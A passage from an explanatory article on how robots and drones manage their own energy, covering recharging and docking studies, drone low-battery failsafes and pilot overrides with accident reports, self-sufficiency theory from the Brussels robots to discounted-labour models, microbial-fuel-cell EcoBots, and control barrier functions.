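| Hawes and colleagues, 2015 | 7 runs that ended | 1 ended by a person (14%), 2 by the project's own software (29%), 4 by other software or hardware (57%) |
| Hawes and colleagues, 2015 | 2,288 attempts to recover from trouble while moving | 74% after finding no valid path, 14% after a bumper press, 11% after sticking on carpet |

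These counts don't combine into one failure rate, because a missed docking, a blocked path and a dead computer are different kinds of event. But they do suggest that trouble with movement was very common and usually survivable, and that the long runs ended for other reasons. The 28-day run stopped when the motors no longer responded to commands. Another ended when a decorator switched the robot off, which also shows how easily a person could override it.

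### Changing the battery instead

Boston Dynamics' humanoid Atlas follows the same rule but swaps its batteries instead of waiting through step 6. By the company's figures, the swap would take little more than 1 per cent of the robot's time. A spare battery can charge at the station while the robot works.

Swapping a battery is a harder movement than rolling onto a pair of contacts. A robot that removes its only source of power can't insert the next one, so something has to keep it running in between. Unlike the docking counts for the older robots, the company's figures for a normal swap don't show how often swaps fail or what Atlas does when one fails.

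### What made recharging reliable

Robots did much better when they could easily find the charger. In *Learning to Navigate from Scratch using World Models and Curiosity*, the main cause of failure was drift, the error that builds up when a robot estimates its position from its wheel rotations. Each docking corrected the estimate in the small space, but in the large one the dock could be up to a metre from where the robot expected it, and the robot failed to find it. The STRANDS robots also corrected their position estimates at every docking, and between dockings they navigated using a map of fixed features such as walls.

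A check for current matters because a robot can stop in the right place at a charger and still receive no power. Without this check, Mod I would have stood at the first dead socket until its battery ran out. No one seems to have measured how many failures the check prevents, but it takes little to add and lets the robot try again.

The evidence for retrying is stronger. When a STRANDS robot found no path, it could wait and try again, or reverse along the route it had just taken. About 900 of the 2,288 recovery attempts in 2015 (39 per cent) succeeded, meaning no new failure followed within a minute or a metre of travel. The robots often tried again after a failed attempt, so this rate understates how often they eventually got free. Hawes and colleagues point out that any of these failures could have ended a run, since a stuck robot can't return to its charger.

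When the robot's bumper was pressed, a hardware cut-off stopped the drive motors, however low the battery was. The robot could then only ask for a push, by voice and on its screen, until somebody freed it. This worked in 177 of 325 attempts. The safety cut-off took priority over recharging, which was practical because the robot could call for help in a building full of people.

None of these measures helps if the recharging rule never runs. Twice during Sobi's 16 days, a software error stopped the signal that should have sent the robot to charge. Sobi never tried to dock, so nothing triggered a retry or a call for help, and a person had to step in before it shut down.

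## Drones that fly home on a low battery, and who can stop them

A drone with a low battery can't stop and wait for a passer-by to help, as the STRANDS robots could, because it uses power even to hover. Many drones therefore fly home or land by themselves before the battery is empty. Engineers call this automatic response to trouble a *failsafe*. Most drones don't recharge themselves when they get back, so a person changes the battery. The failsafe responds to low energy, but it mainly prevents a crash. It can also take over from a pilot who is flying the drone.

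### Warning, return and forced landing

A drone needs more than one low-battery threshold, because flying home usually takes more energy than landing on the spot. In *Default Battery Failsafe Level*, an online discussion among drone developers, one contributor suggested that the drone return at 3.5 volts per cell and land immediately at 3.2.

ArduPilot, a free autopilot program, offers the same two stages. According to ArduPilot's *Battery Failsafe*, the default for the higher level is 10.5 volts, or 3.5 volts per cell for a three-cell battery. The failsafe triggers only if the voltage stays below this level for more than ten seconds, so a brief dip under heavy load doesn't send the drone home. Users can also set a level by remaining capacity, with 20 per cent as the suggested value. The recommended action at the higher level is to return, or to land if the drone has no good estimate of its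 position. At the optional lower level, it is to land.

PX4, another free autopilot, adds an earlier warning level. An older PX4 *Parameter Reference* lists a default of 7 per cent for the level that commonly starts a return. The American drone maker Skydio uses the same settings, and its *Supported MAVLink Parameters* also lists 7 per cent for this level, with a warning at 15 per cent and an emergency level of 5 per cent that commonly makes the drone land.

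The Chinese manufacturer DJI makes the return depend on where the drone is. DJI (2025) explains that the Matrice 4, a professional model, shows a warning and a countdown when it has just enough charge to fly home. The drone returns if the pilot confirms or does nothing. If the pilot cancels and flies on, the drone lands by itself once it has only enough charge to descend from its current height. On an earlier model, the Mavic Pro, the countdown lasted ten seconds, according to DJI (2016).

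| Stage | DJI Matrice 4 | PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration*, recommended setting | ArduPilot, suggested setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Message and countdown; the pilot can cancel the coming return | Message only | Alarm, at the same level as the return |
| Return | The pilot can cancel with a button | The pilot can usually cancel by changing flight mode | The pilot can cancel by changing flight mode |
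| Forced landing | The pilot can't cancel, but can steer and change the speed of descent | The pilot can usually cancel by changing flight mode | The pilot can cancel by changing flight mode |

Before most failsafe actions, PX4 by default holds the drone in place for a set time so that the pilot can notice and override. Moving the control sticks during this pause has no effect, so a pilot who wants to take over has to know to change the flight mode, which determines how much of the flying the autopilot does. With ArduPilot, a pilot who cancels the return loses some protection, because the failsafe won't act again unless the owner has set up the second level.

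### Working out when to turn back

With the recommended setting, PX4 also sends the drone home when its estimated remaining flight time falls to the estimated time it needs to get back, even if the charge is above the fixed level. The return time covers the climb, descent and landing, and includes a safety margin. Pilots call this turn-back point "bingo fuel".

An example shows how much the answer can vary. DJI gives its Mavic 4 Pro a flight time of 51 minutes at a steady 9 metres per second in still air, which is about 2 per cent of the battery per minute. Suppose that a drone like this is 3 kilometres from home and always flies at 9 metres per second through the air. It needs 4 per cent for climbing and landing, and its owner wants 10 per cent left at the end. The charge at which it must turn back, in per cent, is then

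2 × (minutes of flight home) + 4 + 10.

A headwind slows the drone over the ground and makes the flight longer.

| Headwind on the way home | Speed over the ground | Flight home | Charge at which return must begin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 m/s | 5.6 minutes | 25% |
| 5 m/s | 4 m/s | 12.5 minutes | 39% |
| 7 m/s | 2 m/s | 25 minutes | 64% |
| 8 m/s | 1 m/s | 50 minutes | More than a full battery |

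The outward flight can lead the pilot to underestimate how much battery the return will take. With a 5 m/s wind behind it, the drone covers the 3 kilometres in under four minutes and uses about 7 per cent of its battery, but it needs 25 per cent to fly back against the same wind.

If this drone relied on fixed levels alone, starting back at 7 per cent and having to land at 5, it would have only one minute of flight to get home. That is enough for 540 metres in still air, or 240 metres into the 5 m/s headwind. PX4 can calculate a better turning point only if it has an estimate of the remaining flight time. For batteries that PX4 measures itself, the owner has to enter the battery's capacity, which is unset by default. Otherwise, the distance-aware return never starts, and PX4 doesn't warn the pilot that it is time to turn back.

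In November 2020, strong wind prevented a drone from returning to its pilot during a police operation in the English town of Poole. *DJI Matrice M210 Version 1* (2022), a report from Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB), reconstructs the flight from the drone's logs. One of its two batteries disconnected 24 seconds after take-off. The drone then limited how far it could tilt, which DJI said was for safety, but this also reduced its top speed. The wind peaked at about 17 m/s, above the manufacturer's limit of 12 m/s. When the pilot ordered a return, the drone eventually went into return mode but kept drifting away. It began a forced landing with the working battery at 23 per cent, hit the wall of a house and ended up on a first-floor balcony.

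### Why a forced landing can outrank the pilot

By the time a Matrice 4 begins a forced landing, it has about enough charge to get down and its rotors provide all its lift, so cancelling the landing would gain the pilot very little flying time. The pilot can still choose where it lands, within a short distance. DJI's *Phantom 4 Pro/Pro+ User Manual* (2016) said pilots could push the stick up during a forced landing to make the drone hover while they found a better spot. The Matrice 4 manual says they can slow the descent, but warns that if they keep the stick up, the drone will crash when the battery runs out.

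A crash of this kind can kill someone. At the Henley Royal Regatta in June 2022, a 28-kilogram camera drone ran out of power 50 metres up and fell onto a boat carrying six people. Nobody was hurt, although one of the batteries came to rest between two passengers. AAIB's *Freefly Systems Inc. Alta X* (2023) puts the impact energy at about 13,700 joules, and cites Australian research that classes head impacts above 120 joules as causing severe damage.

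The pilot had lowered the warning level from the manufacturer's 44 volts to 42, and was probably making a sixth flight on batteries that were due to be changed after three. When the warning came, the pilot flew back towards the landing pontoon, and the drone lost power almost directly above it. An automatic landing at 44 volts might still have put the drone in the river, but it would have come down much more slowly. The AAIB concluded that the pilot might have landed it safely if the warning had come at the recommended level.

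The forced landing still counts as a self-maintenance drive, because it keeps the drone from destroying itself. But the main reason to let it overrule the pilot is that a falling drone could hurt people below. A pilot can reasonably choose to risk an expensive drone for a few more seconds of film, but not to risk injuring passengers on a boat.

### Harm from the failsafe itself

Some drones begin their return by climbing, to clear trees and buildings on the way. The Matrice 4 may first rise to a preset height, 100 metres by default. In October 2025, a pilot in Kettering was already flying a different DJI model home at low level when its low-battery return started. The drone climbed into overhead power lines before the pilot cancelled the return (AAIB, 2026). Two months later, during a night search for a missing person in Willington, County Durham, a pilot cancelled a low-battery return, then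 flew the drone manually and hit a power line that nobody had seen (AAIB, 2026).

A drone can also climb at the wrong moment in a forced landing. AAIB (2025) describes a drone whose emergency landing procedure began with a climb to 15 metres. The procedure started just as the pilot was landing the drone. Surprised to see it rise, the pilot cut power to the motors, and the drone fell about 6 metres.

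Other forced landings have ended in water. Aviation Safety Network, an online accident database, describes a search drone launched from a ship in the English Channel. The ship had to change course and overtook the drone, which was limited to flying within 500 metres of its recorded take-off point. The pilot had to keep updating that point to bring the drone closer to the ship. After 28 minutes the battery was low, and the drone landed itself in the sea. DJI warns that the Matrice 4's downward cameras may not work properly over water, so the drone may fail to avoid water when it lands.

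The AAIB based its reports on the Kettering, Willington and emergency-climb cases largely on what the pilots told it, without a full investigation. No one can calculate a failure rate from reports like these. DJI told the AAIB in 2021 that it estimated there were tens of millions of drone flights a year, and a successful return does not usually lead to an accident report.

Even when pilots can override a return, they may not manage to do it. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* describes a demonstration flight beside a prison in Georgia in May 2021. The pilot, rather than a low battery, triggered this return. The home point was inside a buffer zone that the drone's software wouldn't let it enter, so the drone stopped short and hovered about 2 metres above the ground over a parked vehicle. It didn't respond to the control sticks because it was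 still in return mode. The pilot turned that mode off four times, which would have restored control, but turned it back on within seconds each time.

The pilot then grabbed the landing gear and tried to drag the drone clear, but it held its position. While the pilot was trying to pull out the batteries, a propeller struck one of the pilot's hands and damaged tendons and nerves. In Ashby's terms, switching out of return mode would have been an order, but the pull on the landing gear was a disturbance, so the drone pushed back as it would against the wind.

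The battery reading also matters more when the pilot doesn't have the final decision. In December 2022, a DJI drone took off to survey a building site in Garstang, Lancashire. While the pilot checked the controls at about head height, the indicated charge dropped rapidly from 95 to 88 per cent. That was still enough for the planned flight, so the pilot continued. The drone then gave no warning at 30 per cent, reported a critically low battery and began a landing that the pilot could not cancel. According to AAIB's *DJI Mavic 2 Enterprise Zoom* (2023), it flew erratically, stopped responding to the controls and hit a site worker on the arm, causing no injury. Afterwards the battery's own indicator showed between 50 and 75 per cent, and investigators couldn't explain the difference.

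A battery that reports too much charge is at least as dangerous as one that reports too little. AAIB (2019) describes another DJI drone with this fault. The drone began a forced landing because of low voltage, but lost all power less than 2.5 seconds later and fell. Letting the pilot cancel would have made no difference there, though it might have helped at Garstang if the battery really was half full and the drone had still responded.

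ArduPilot's developers let the pilot take back control at every stage, while DJI's withhold it at the last one. A drone's need for power doesn't determine whether the pilot should be able to take back control, so the designers have to choose. They can state their choice for each stage in a manual, where pilots and regulators can check it. At the last stage, they are often deciding for people on the ground who have no controls, like the worker at Garstang.

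## Dividing time between work and refuelling: the Brussels robots and the theory of self-sufficiency

After a drone flies home, a person usually changes its battery. A robot that runs for months has to recharge and return to its job repeatedly, so it must divide its time between working and recharging. The threshold rule does this crudely, since it ignores the distance to the charger and the amount of work waiting.

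*Self-sufficiency* is a robot's ability to obtain at least as much energy as it uses over the long run, without human help. Researchers who studied it in the 1990s took many of their ideas from animal behaviour, since animals also have to fit feeding around their other activities.

### The fungus eater

The Japanese psychologist Masanao Toda posed the problem in the early 1960s. He thought psychologists would learn more from complete creatures, even simple ones, than from separate tests of memory or perception. He imagined a robot, the "fungus eater", that mines uranium ore on a distant planet and lives on the fungus that grows there. Pfeifer and Scheier, in *Embodied Cognitive Science*, explain that everything the robot does, including thinking, uses energy, and that it dies if its fungus store runs out. The planet is too far away for remote control, so the robot has to decide for itself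 when to stop mining and look for food.

Toda gave ore a value of its own, but valued fungus only for the ore that eating it allowed the robot to collect. An instrumental drive rests on the same reasoning.

Wawerla (2010), in *Task-Switching for Self-Sufficient Robots*, points out two flaws in the story. The fungus store has no upper limit, so the robot could gather all the fungus first and spend the rest of its life mining. Ore is also worth as much tomorrow as today, so the robot loses nothing by sleeping before it starts. Toda and a colleague later turned the story into a game with a fixed number of rounds, but this nearly removed the dilemma, because a player who concentrated on ore still picked up fungus in any round that offered nothing else. Wawerla calculates that in one of the published examples, a robot that always concentrated on ore would find about six of the seven fungi it needed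 to last the game.

A robot can also spend too long refuelling. Pfeifer and Scheier describe one that collects drinks cans but stays at its charger until so many have piled up that it can never clear them, even if it does nothing else. They call this an irrecoverable deficit and don't consider the robot self-sufficient. If self-sufficiency concerns only energy, the robot is self-sufficient but bad at its job.

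### A charging station with competitors

Around 1990, the AI researcher Luc Steels and David McFarland, an Oxford specialist in animal behaviour, set out to reconstruct Grey Walter's tortoise experiment at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel. The team built the robots from Lego with digital electronics, as Steels describes in *Intelligence with Representation*. The robots steered towards a light at the charging station, as the tortoises had, but could also measure how much energy was left in their batteries.

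Once the robots could recharge, Steels wondered why one would ever leave the charging station if staying there guaranteed "eternal life". The team therefore added "competitors", boxes containing lamps that drew on the same limited energy supply, so brighter lamps left less energy for charging. A robot could dim a lamp by repeatedly bumping into its box, but the lamp slowly brightened again. Constructor University's *The Basic Ecosystem* describes dimming the lamps as a working task "paid in energy".

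*A case study in the behavior-oriented design of autonomous agents*, by Steels, describes the six behaviours the team programmed. The robot drives forward, backs away when it hits something, steers around obstacles that its infrared sensors detect, heads for the station's blue light, heads for the lamps' yellow light, and stands still while charging. All six run at once, and the controller adds their effects on the two wheels. In Brooks's subsumption architecture, by contrast, a higher-priority behaviour suppresses the others. When a Brussels robot hits a wall, the forward behaviour stays active, but the command to back away is much stronger.

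As the robot's battery runs down, the blue light attracts it more. The yellow lights attract it more when it needs energy but the station is supplying little, and less as the lamps dim. A robot on its way to the charger may still stop to push a box it passes.

The robot doesn't need to reach a set battery level to leave the charger either. As the battery fills, it draws less current, which weakens the command to stand still until the forward drive moves the robot out. The current also drops if the lamps are taking most of the energy, so the robot leaves with its battery partly charged and can then dim the lamps.

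The robot parks in the station and dims the lamps without a written routine for either. The blue light draws it towards the station, where it usually hits the side, backs off and tries again. It generally ends up in the right place after one or two attempts. The yellow light draws it towards a box, which it hits and backs away from, and the light keeps drawing it back until the lamp is too dim to attract it. The robot bumps a box with a stronger lamp more times, although the program doesn't specify how many.

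Steels reports that the complete system worked with either one or two robots, and that observers unfamiliar with the design thought the two were cooperating. But he gives no running times and doesn't say how often a robot ran out of power. The team was still building a sturdier version meant to run for days. Steels also says that the team set up the experiment so that one robot could not survive alone, which is hard to reconcile with his report that the system worked with one. The demonstration is therefore good evidence that simple behaviours can combine into a cycle of working and charging, but weak evidence that the robots could sustain that cycle.

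### What the robots learned

The team designed the basic behaviours by hand but let the robots learn how much work to do. A "work" parameter set how strongly the boxes attracted a robot. The robot lowered this parameter slightly if its battery was full and the station still had energy to spare, and raised it if the station ran short while the robot was charging. The team couldn't calculate the right value in advance because it depended on how the batteries behaved and how long a robot took to find the charger.

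Two robots in the arena sometimes ended up sharing the work equally, but in other runs one did twice as much as the other. Steels explains that if robot A happens to work a little less, robot B finds less energy at the station and works harder on its next cycle. This leaves more energy for A, which then works even less. The process has a limit, because if B worked so hard that it ran out of energy, A would fail too.

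Steels (1996), *Discovering the Competitors*, also tested learning in simulation, with a robot that had to discover that it could keep going only by fighting the lamps. Wawerla explains that the robot began with the basic behaviours but no rules about when to use them. It tried random links between a sensor and a behaviour, such as one that made it head for the charger more strongly as its battery fell. After a short trial, it kept a link if the midpoint between its highest and lowest energy levels had risen. The robot started in a small, easy arena, where it was likely to find the charger by chance.

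Andreas Birk, who also worked on the Brussels robots, objected that this measure was too slow to save a robot in immediate danger. He added a faster signal based on the current the robot was using. A rise counted as bad, since a robot pushing against a wall uses more current, and a fall counted as good, since docking reduces the drain on the battery. Wawerla could not find out whether anyone had tested this scheme, even in simulation.

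In each of these experiments the designers chose energy as the measure of success. The robots learned how to obtain it, but the drive was still built in. (Another team evolved recharging in a robot without rewarding it for energy.)

### The basic cycle

McFarland and his colleague Emmet Spier described such a robot's life as a *basic cycle* of working, finding fuel and refuelling. In the version in *Basic cycles, utility and opportunism in self-sufficient robots* (McFarland and Spier, 1997), the robot also earns money for its owner, and one can plot its energy against its money. While it works, money rises and energy falls. While it looks for fuel, energy keeps falling and money stays the same. While it refuels, energy rises, and money falls if the robot has to pay.

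If working and refuelling balance, the robot ends each loop on this graph with at least as much energy as it had at the start. If it ends every loop with slightly less, it will eventually run out, even though it recharges each time. Wawerla points out that the cycle has no separate stage for the trip from the charger back to work, which can also take time and energy.

To carry out the basic cycle, a self-sufficient robot's controller needs a rule for choosing the next activity. For each activity, McFarland and Spier's rule multiplies the *deficit*, or how urgently the robot needs something, by the *cue*, or how readily it can get it. The robot does the activity with the higher product.

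The multiplication comes from a theory of animal feeding that McFarland and Richard Sibly published in 1976. They assumed that the harm from a deficit grows with its square, so being twice as short of food is four times as bad. If an animal reduces a deficit *d* by a small amount *x*, the harm falls from *d*² to (*d* − *x*)², a reduction of about 2*dx*. A minute of eating therefore helps most when the animal is very hungry and can eat quickly. Comparing 2*dx* for food and water gives the same answer as multiplying each deficit by the rate at which the animal can reduce it and comparing the results. According to Wawerla, McFarland and Sibly chose the square purely for mathematical reasons, so the formula isn't a measured fact about animals.

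The cue combines how much of the resource is available with how quickly the robot can take it in. A person, for example, can eat the same bowl of soup faster with a spoon than with chopsticks. McFarland and Spier calculated the cue on real robots from current sensor readings.

Suppose a robot's work is dimming lamps. Its energy deficit is 100 minus its battery percentage, its work deficit ranges from 0 to 100, and each cue ranges from 0 to 1.

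| Situation | Fuel: deficit × cue | Work: deficit × cue | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery at 60%, charger far away, lamp close | 40 × 0.3 = 12 | 50 × 0.8 = 40 | Work |
| Battery at 60%, charger close, lamp far away | 40 × 0.9 = 36 | 50 × 0.4 = 20 | Refuel |
| Battery at 30%, charger far away, little work left | 70 × 0.3 = 21 | 20 × 0.8 = 16 | Refuel |
| Battery at 5%, charger out of sight, little work left | 95 × 0 = 0 | 20 × 0.8 = 16 | Work |

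The battery level is the same in the first two rows, but the robot refuels only when the charger is close. With a threshold rule set at 20 per cent, it would have missed that opportunity. In the last row, though, the robot keeps working with an almost empty battery, because one factor is zero and so the product is zero.

Spier dealt with this by adding an "ambient cue", a small value that stands for the assumption that a charger exists somewhere. With an ambient cue of 0.1, the fuel score in the last row is only 9.5, so the robot keeps working. With 0.2, the score is 19, and the robot starts to search for a charger.

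Spier and McFarland also compared the cue-and-deficit rule with four others in simulations of an agent that needed two resources. It did very well in every type of environment, and only one alternative beat it, in one type. That alternative calculated costs more elaborately and took the nearest resource whenever the one it favoured was out of sight. Wawerla, however, judged the two about equal from the published graphs. Always going for the nearest resource also did remarkably well, while always pursuing the most urgent need did poorly. The results suggest that a robot gains a lot by using what is nearby, but they don't show that it has to multiply cue by deficit to do so.

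### What the owner wants

A Brussels robot worked so that it could recharge, whereas people who buy a robot usually want it to recharge so that it can work. Wawerla and Vaughan (2008) base their theory on this difference in *Optimal Robot Recharging Strategies For Time Discounted Labour*. They argue that the owner wants the work done and doesn't care how long the robot lasts. They therefore consider survival, which Birk used to score his robots, the wrong measure for a machine with a job. They also criticise the cue-and-deficit rule for being based only on present conditions. It doesn't account for what is lost in switching between activities, and it's unclear how it would handle work that loses value with delay.

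In their model, a robot spends time and energy travelling between a charger and a place of work, and it earns a reward only while working. The model discounts that reward by a factor β for each second that passes, so a second of work that starts after *t* seconds is worth about β^*t*. A rescue robot would have a much lower β than one collecting rock samples on Mars.

When should this robot stop working? Wawerla and Vaughan find only two sensible answers. It can leave when it has just enough energy to reach the charger, or it can work until the battery is empty. Leaving any earlier would postpone work that it could do now, and leaving later would strand it on the way. Let *R*₀ be the value of the first working period and *T* the length of a full cycle. A robot that recharges for ever then earns

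*R*₀ + *R*₀β^*T* + *R*₀β^2*T* + … = *R*₀ / (1 − β^*T*).

A robot that runs itself down earns *R*₀ plus a bonus, because it spends energy on work that a recharging robot needs for its trip to the charger. If the bonus is worth more than all the later cycles combined, the owner is better off letting the robot run down. This comparison is the same in every cycle, so a robot that should recharge once should always recharge.

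Wawerla and Vaughan tested the model in a simulated office. The robot had a 2.8 amp-hour battery, used 2 amps while driving and 4 while working, and took about 85 seconds to travel between the charger and its work. The energy for one trip could power about 42 seconds of work. The model predicted that recharging would be worthwhile only if β was above 0.9979 per second, and in the simulations it became worthwhile at close to the same value.

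At 0.9979 per second, work loses half its value every five and a half minutes, which is steeper discounting than it may look, and few jobs are so urgent. For a robot cleaning an office, β would be far closer to 1, and recharging would easily be worth the time. The model also leaves out the cost of recovering or replacing a stranded robot, which makes letting the battery run out look better than it often is. Wawerla and Vaughan are right that survival need not be the best policy, but judging by their own numbers, it probably is for most ordinary work.

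In the model, charging fully is also not always best. At β = 0.9997, the predicted best charging time was 1,219 seconds per cycle, and the best time in simulation was 1,170. A full charge would take 5,040 seconds, so the best policy was to leave with the battery about a quarter full. By the model's formula, a robot that started empty and always charged fully would earn only about 55 per cent as much discounted reward as one following the best policy. It would spend a larger share of its time working, but it wouldn't start work for 85 minutes. If the robot had to do the job only once, the best charge was a little over half.

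These simulations made recharging easier than it is in practice. Docking always worked, the battery charged at a constant rate, and the robot knew where everything was. In earlier work on a surveying task, Wawerla and Vaughan had also found that an adjustable threshold beat a fixed one, and that a method based on the rate of energy gain beat both by a large margin.

In this theory, the owner controls the robot by choosing β. A lower value makes it start work sooner, and a low enough value makes it stop recharging altogether. The model includes no command that interrupts the robot partway through a cycle. McFarland treated control as separate from self-sufficiency, and called an agent autonomous only if outsiders can't learn enough about its internal workings to control it. Wawerla illustrates the difference with the Mars rovers, which get their own energy from the Sun but move only when mission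 control tells them to.

### When one recharge is worth the trip

We can check the effect of discounting by hand with a small example. A robot earns 1 point for each step of work, and its battery lasts 50 steps. It can recharge once, instantly, but the trip to the charger takes 5 steps. It can also work at the charger, so it doesn't need to travel back.

If the robot never recharges, it works for 50 steps and earns 50 points. If it recharges, it works for 45 steps, travels for 5 and then works for another 50, earning 95 points by step 100. Suppose that points stop counting after a horizon of *H* steps, somewhere between 50 and 100. The robot that recharges then earns *H* − 5 points, so recharging raises its score only if the horizon is longer than 55 steps. For example, recharging earns it 47 points with a horizon of 52, which is 3 fewer than it would get without recharging, and 55 points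 with a horizon of 60, which is 5 more.

Now suppose that discounting replaces the cut-off. After 45 steps, the robot has to choose between working for its last 5 steps and using them to reach the charger. The table gives the value of each option at that moment.

| Discount factor per step | Work for the last 5 steps | Travel, recharge and work for 50 steps | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no discounting) | 5.00 | 50.00 | Recharge |
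| 0.9 | 4.10 | 5.87 | Recharge |
| 0.8 | 3.36 | 1.64 | Run down |

With a discount factor of 0.8, the first step of work after the trip is worth 0.33 points (0.8⁵), and the value of later steps shrinks so quickly that all 50 together are worth less than the 5 steps of work the robot gave up. The trip breaks even at a discount factor of about 0.87.

At 0.9, recharging is clearly better when the time comes, but it makes almost no difference to the total discounted score calculated at the start, which is 9.96 points if the robot recharges and 9.95 if it doesn't. A robot that learned only from its total score could easily miss such a small advantage.

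### Robots that digest their food

A robot powered by digesting food can spend almost its whole cycle refuelling. A team in Bristol began with SlugBot, a project for a robot that would hunt slugs. *Energetically autonomous robots* (Melhuish, Ieropoulos and colleagues, 2006) describes the proposed power supply. A group of robots would bring slugs to a shared digester, which would produce methane for a fuel cell. The robots would then recharge from the fuel cell's electricity. This would keep the heavy equipment off the robots, but they could never go far from the digester.

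That was only a proposal, and the University of the West of England's *Energy Autonomy* says that the team moved on from SlugBot to the EcoBots. These digested their food on board in *microbial fuel cells*, containers in which bacteria break down food and release electrons that flow through a circuit. EcoBot-I ran on sugar and followed light. According to The Engineer's *The rise of the energy autonomous robot*, it eventually poisoned itself with its by-products.

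EcoBot-II had eight cells containing bacteria from sewage sludge, and the researchers put one dead fly in each. The cells produced too little power to run the motors continuously, so capacitors stored the energy until it reached an upper level. The robot then drove towards a light, measured the temperature and sent the reading by radio until the energy fell to a lower level. Melhuish and colleagues call this "pulsed behaviour". Unlike a robot vacuum, which works until low energy interrupts it, EcoBot-II waited until it had enough energy to work.

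In *Artificial symbiosis*, Ieropoulos, Melhuish and colleagues report that in short runs the robot moved for 2 to 3 seconds about every 14 minutes, or roughly 0.3 per cent of the time. It travelled 2 to 3 centimetres in each burst and took six hours on average to cover 50 centimetres. The researchers had first run the cells down to a low current to make sure that the energy came from the flies.

In longer tests, the robot lasted 11 days on average and travelled about 2 metres. At the pace of the short runs it would have gone more than 20 metres, so its bursts must have become shorter or less frequent. It worked for up to 12 days on eight flies, but it wasn't self-sufficient, because people supplied the flies and, for the first five days, moistened the cells' outer electrodes once a day. The robot also had no way to catch food or get rid of waste. Philamore, Ieropoulos and Stinchcombe later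 worked on the feeding problem with a soft robot that takes in food from water to supply a fuel-cell "stomach".

EcoBot-II never had to return to a charger, because it carried its power source. But its designers still had to choose how much energy it should store before moving, as Wawerla and Vaughan did for their office robot. Ieropoulos and colleagues had found that the longer they left the cells disconnected, the bigger the burst of energy on reconnection. They estimated that better timing could improve the robot's performance tenfold, but did not try it in these experiments.

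## Survival as a limit on the task: robots governed by energy constraints

Under McFarland and Spier's rule, a robot weighs fuel against work, and Wawerla and Vaughan's model lets a robot run its battery flat if the work is urgent enough. In *Persistification of Robotic Tasks*, Notomista and Egerstedt (2019) rule out this tradeoff. Their robots follow the assigned task as closely as they can, but must never strand themselves without charge. They call adding this condition to a task *persistification*, because the robots can then keep working for much longer than one battery charge lasts.

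The wider approach is called robot ecology. An early paper, *Robot ecology* (2018), starts from the close dependence of organisms on their surroundings and turns the demands of a robot's surroundings into "survival constraints". In the later book *Robot Ecology*, Egerstedt uses such constraints where other engineers would search for the best way to do a task.

There is also a practical argument for constraints. In *Design of robotic swarms for long-term environmental monitoring*, Notomista (2023) points out that objectives can be added or multiplied, with no one right way to combine them, whereas constraints can only be combined by enforcing them all. McFarland and Spier multiplied their objectives. In O'Brien and Arkin's *Adapting to Environmental Dynamics with an Artificial Circadian System*, a simulated solar-powered robot that monitored crop pests chose each activity by a weighted sum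 of its internal needs, its present surroundings and a forecast. The designer had to pick the weights, as well as a minimum time for each activity to stop the robot from repeatedly leaving the charger and coming straight back.

### A margin that may shrink only slowly

The energy constraint rests on a safety margin, *h*:

*h* = charge − reserve − charge needed to reach the charger.

As long as the margin *h* is zero or more, the robot can get back with its reserve intact. PX4's distance-aware return for drones uses a similar comparison, but only to decide when to turn back. Here, *h* can limit every movement the robot makes.

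Some earlier methods would have required that *h* never fall. A robot under that rule could not leave its charger, since working and driving away both reduce the margin. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, describe a looser rule, which in its simplest form lets *h* fall no faster than a fixed multiple of its own size:

rate of change of *h* ≥ −*a* × *h*.

Under this rule, the margin *h* must shrink more slowly as it gets smaller, and it cannot shrink at all once it reaches zero. Even if the robot always uses up its margin as fast as the rule allows, the margin approaches zero without crossing it. If the robot always has a command that satisfies the rule, *h* is a *control barrier function*.

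Suppose a robot has a reserve of 10 per cent, a drain of 1 per cent per second whatever it does, and a top speed of 0.5 metres per second. Each metre from the charger takes two seconds to drive, which uses 2 per cent of the battery. If the robot is 10 metres away with 40 per cent charge, its margin is 40 − 10 − 20 = 10 per cent.

When the robot stays at the same distance, the drain alone reduces the margin by 1 per cent per second. Driving away at full speed doubles this, because the trip home gets longer as well. Driving back at full speed shortens the trip just fast enough to cancel the drain. With a multiple of 0.2 per second, the rule gives these limits:

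| Margin | Fastest permitted fall | What the robot may do |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% per second | Move away at full speed |
| 7.5% | 1.5% per second | Move away at up to half speed |
| 5% | 1% per second | Hold its distance, but go no further |
| 2.5% | 0.5% per second | Return at half speed or faster |
| 0% | None | Return at full speed |

Suppose the robot's job keeps it 10 metres out. It can stay there until its charge falls to 35 per cent, when the margin is 5 per cent. It then starts back slowly, speeds up, and arrives about 25 seconds later with almost exactly its 10 per cent reserve. Driving straight home at full speed would have let it stay only five seconds longer. A larger multiple would make it leave later and turn back more sharply.

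### Changing the command as little as possible

A task controller, separate from the margin, proposes a velocity, and an optimiser looks for the closest permitted velocity by minimising the squared difference between the two. If the proposed velocity already satisfies the rule, the optimiser leaves it unchanged. It repeats the calculation many times a second.

Suppose the margin in the example is 5 per cent and the task controller outputs a velocity of 0.3 metres per second away from the charger and 0.4 sideways. The optimiser removes the outward part and leaves the sideways part, so the robot can keep working at the same distance from the charger. In Brooks's subsumption architecture, a docking behaviour would replace the whole command.

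Ames and colleagues also write the task as a constraint, but with some slack, so the robots may fall short of it and incur a penalty. The limits on energy and collisions have no slack, so when the robots can't satisfy every constraint, they do the task less well.

The optimiser solves only for the present moment, so it doesn't plan when to charge. A robot could leave the charger as soon as its margin allowed and have to return shortly afterwards. Notomista and Egerstedt therefore added a softer condition that pushes the battery towards full once charging has begun, much like the upper level in a threshold rule. When they removed this condition in simulation, the robot went to charge more often and strayed further from its task.

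Their version has a simpler barrier function, which keeps the charge between a minimum and a maximum without subtracting the energy needed for the trip to the charger. A separate map of where charging is possible guides the robot to power. They also assumed that the battery always drains as if the motors were at maximum power. The real battery should therefore last longer than the model predicts, but the robot would make some unnecessary trips to the charger.

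### Tests on ground robots and drones

The early tests took place on the Robotarium, an indoor test bed that researchers can use remotely. Ames and colleagues had six wheeled robots spread out to monitor an area while avoiding two others. The task ran longer than one charge of their simulated batteries would last. Notomista and Egerstedt used seven robots and measured their real batteries, which stayed within the set limits. Coverage of the area got worse whenever robots left to charge. Neither team reports how long its robots ran.

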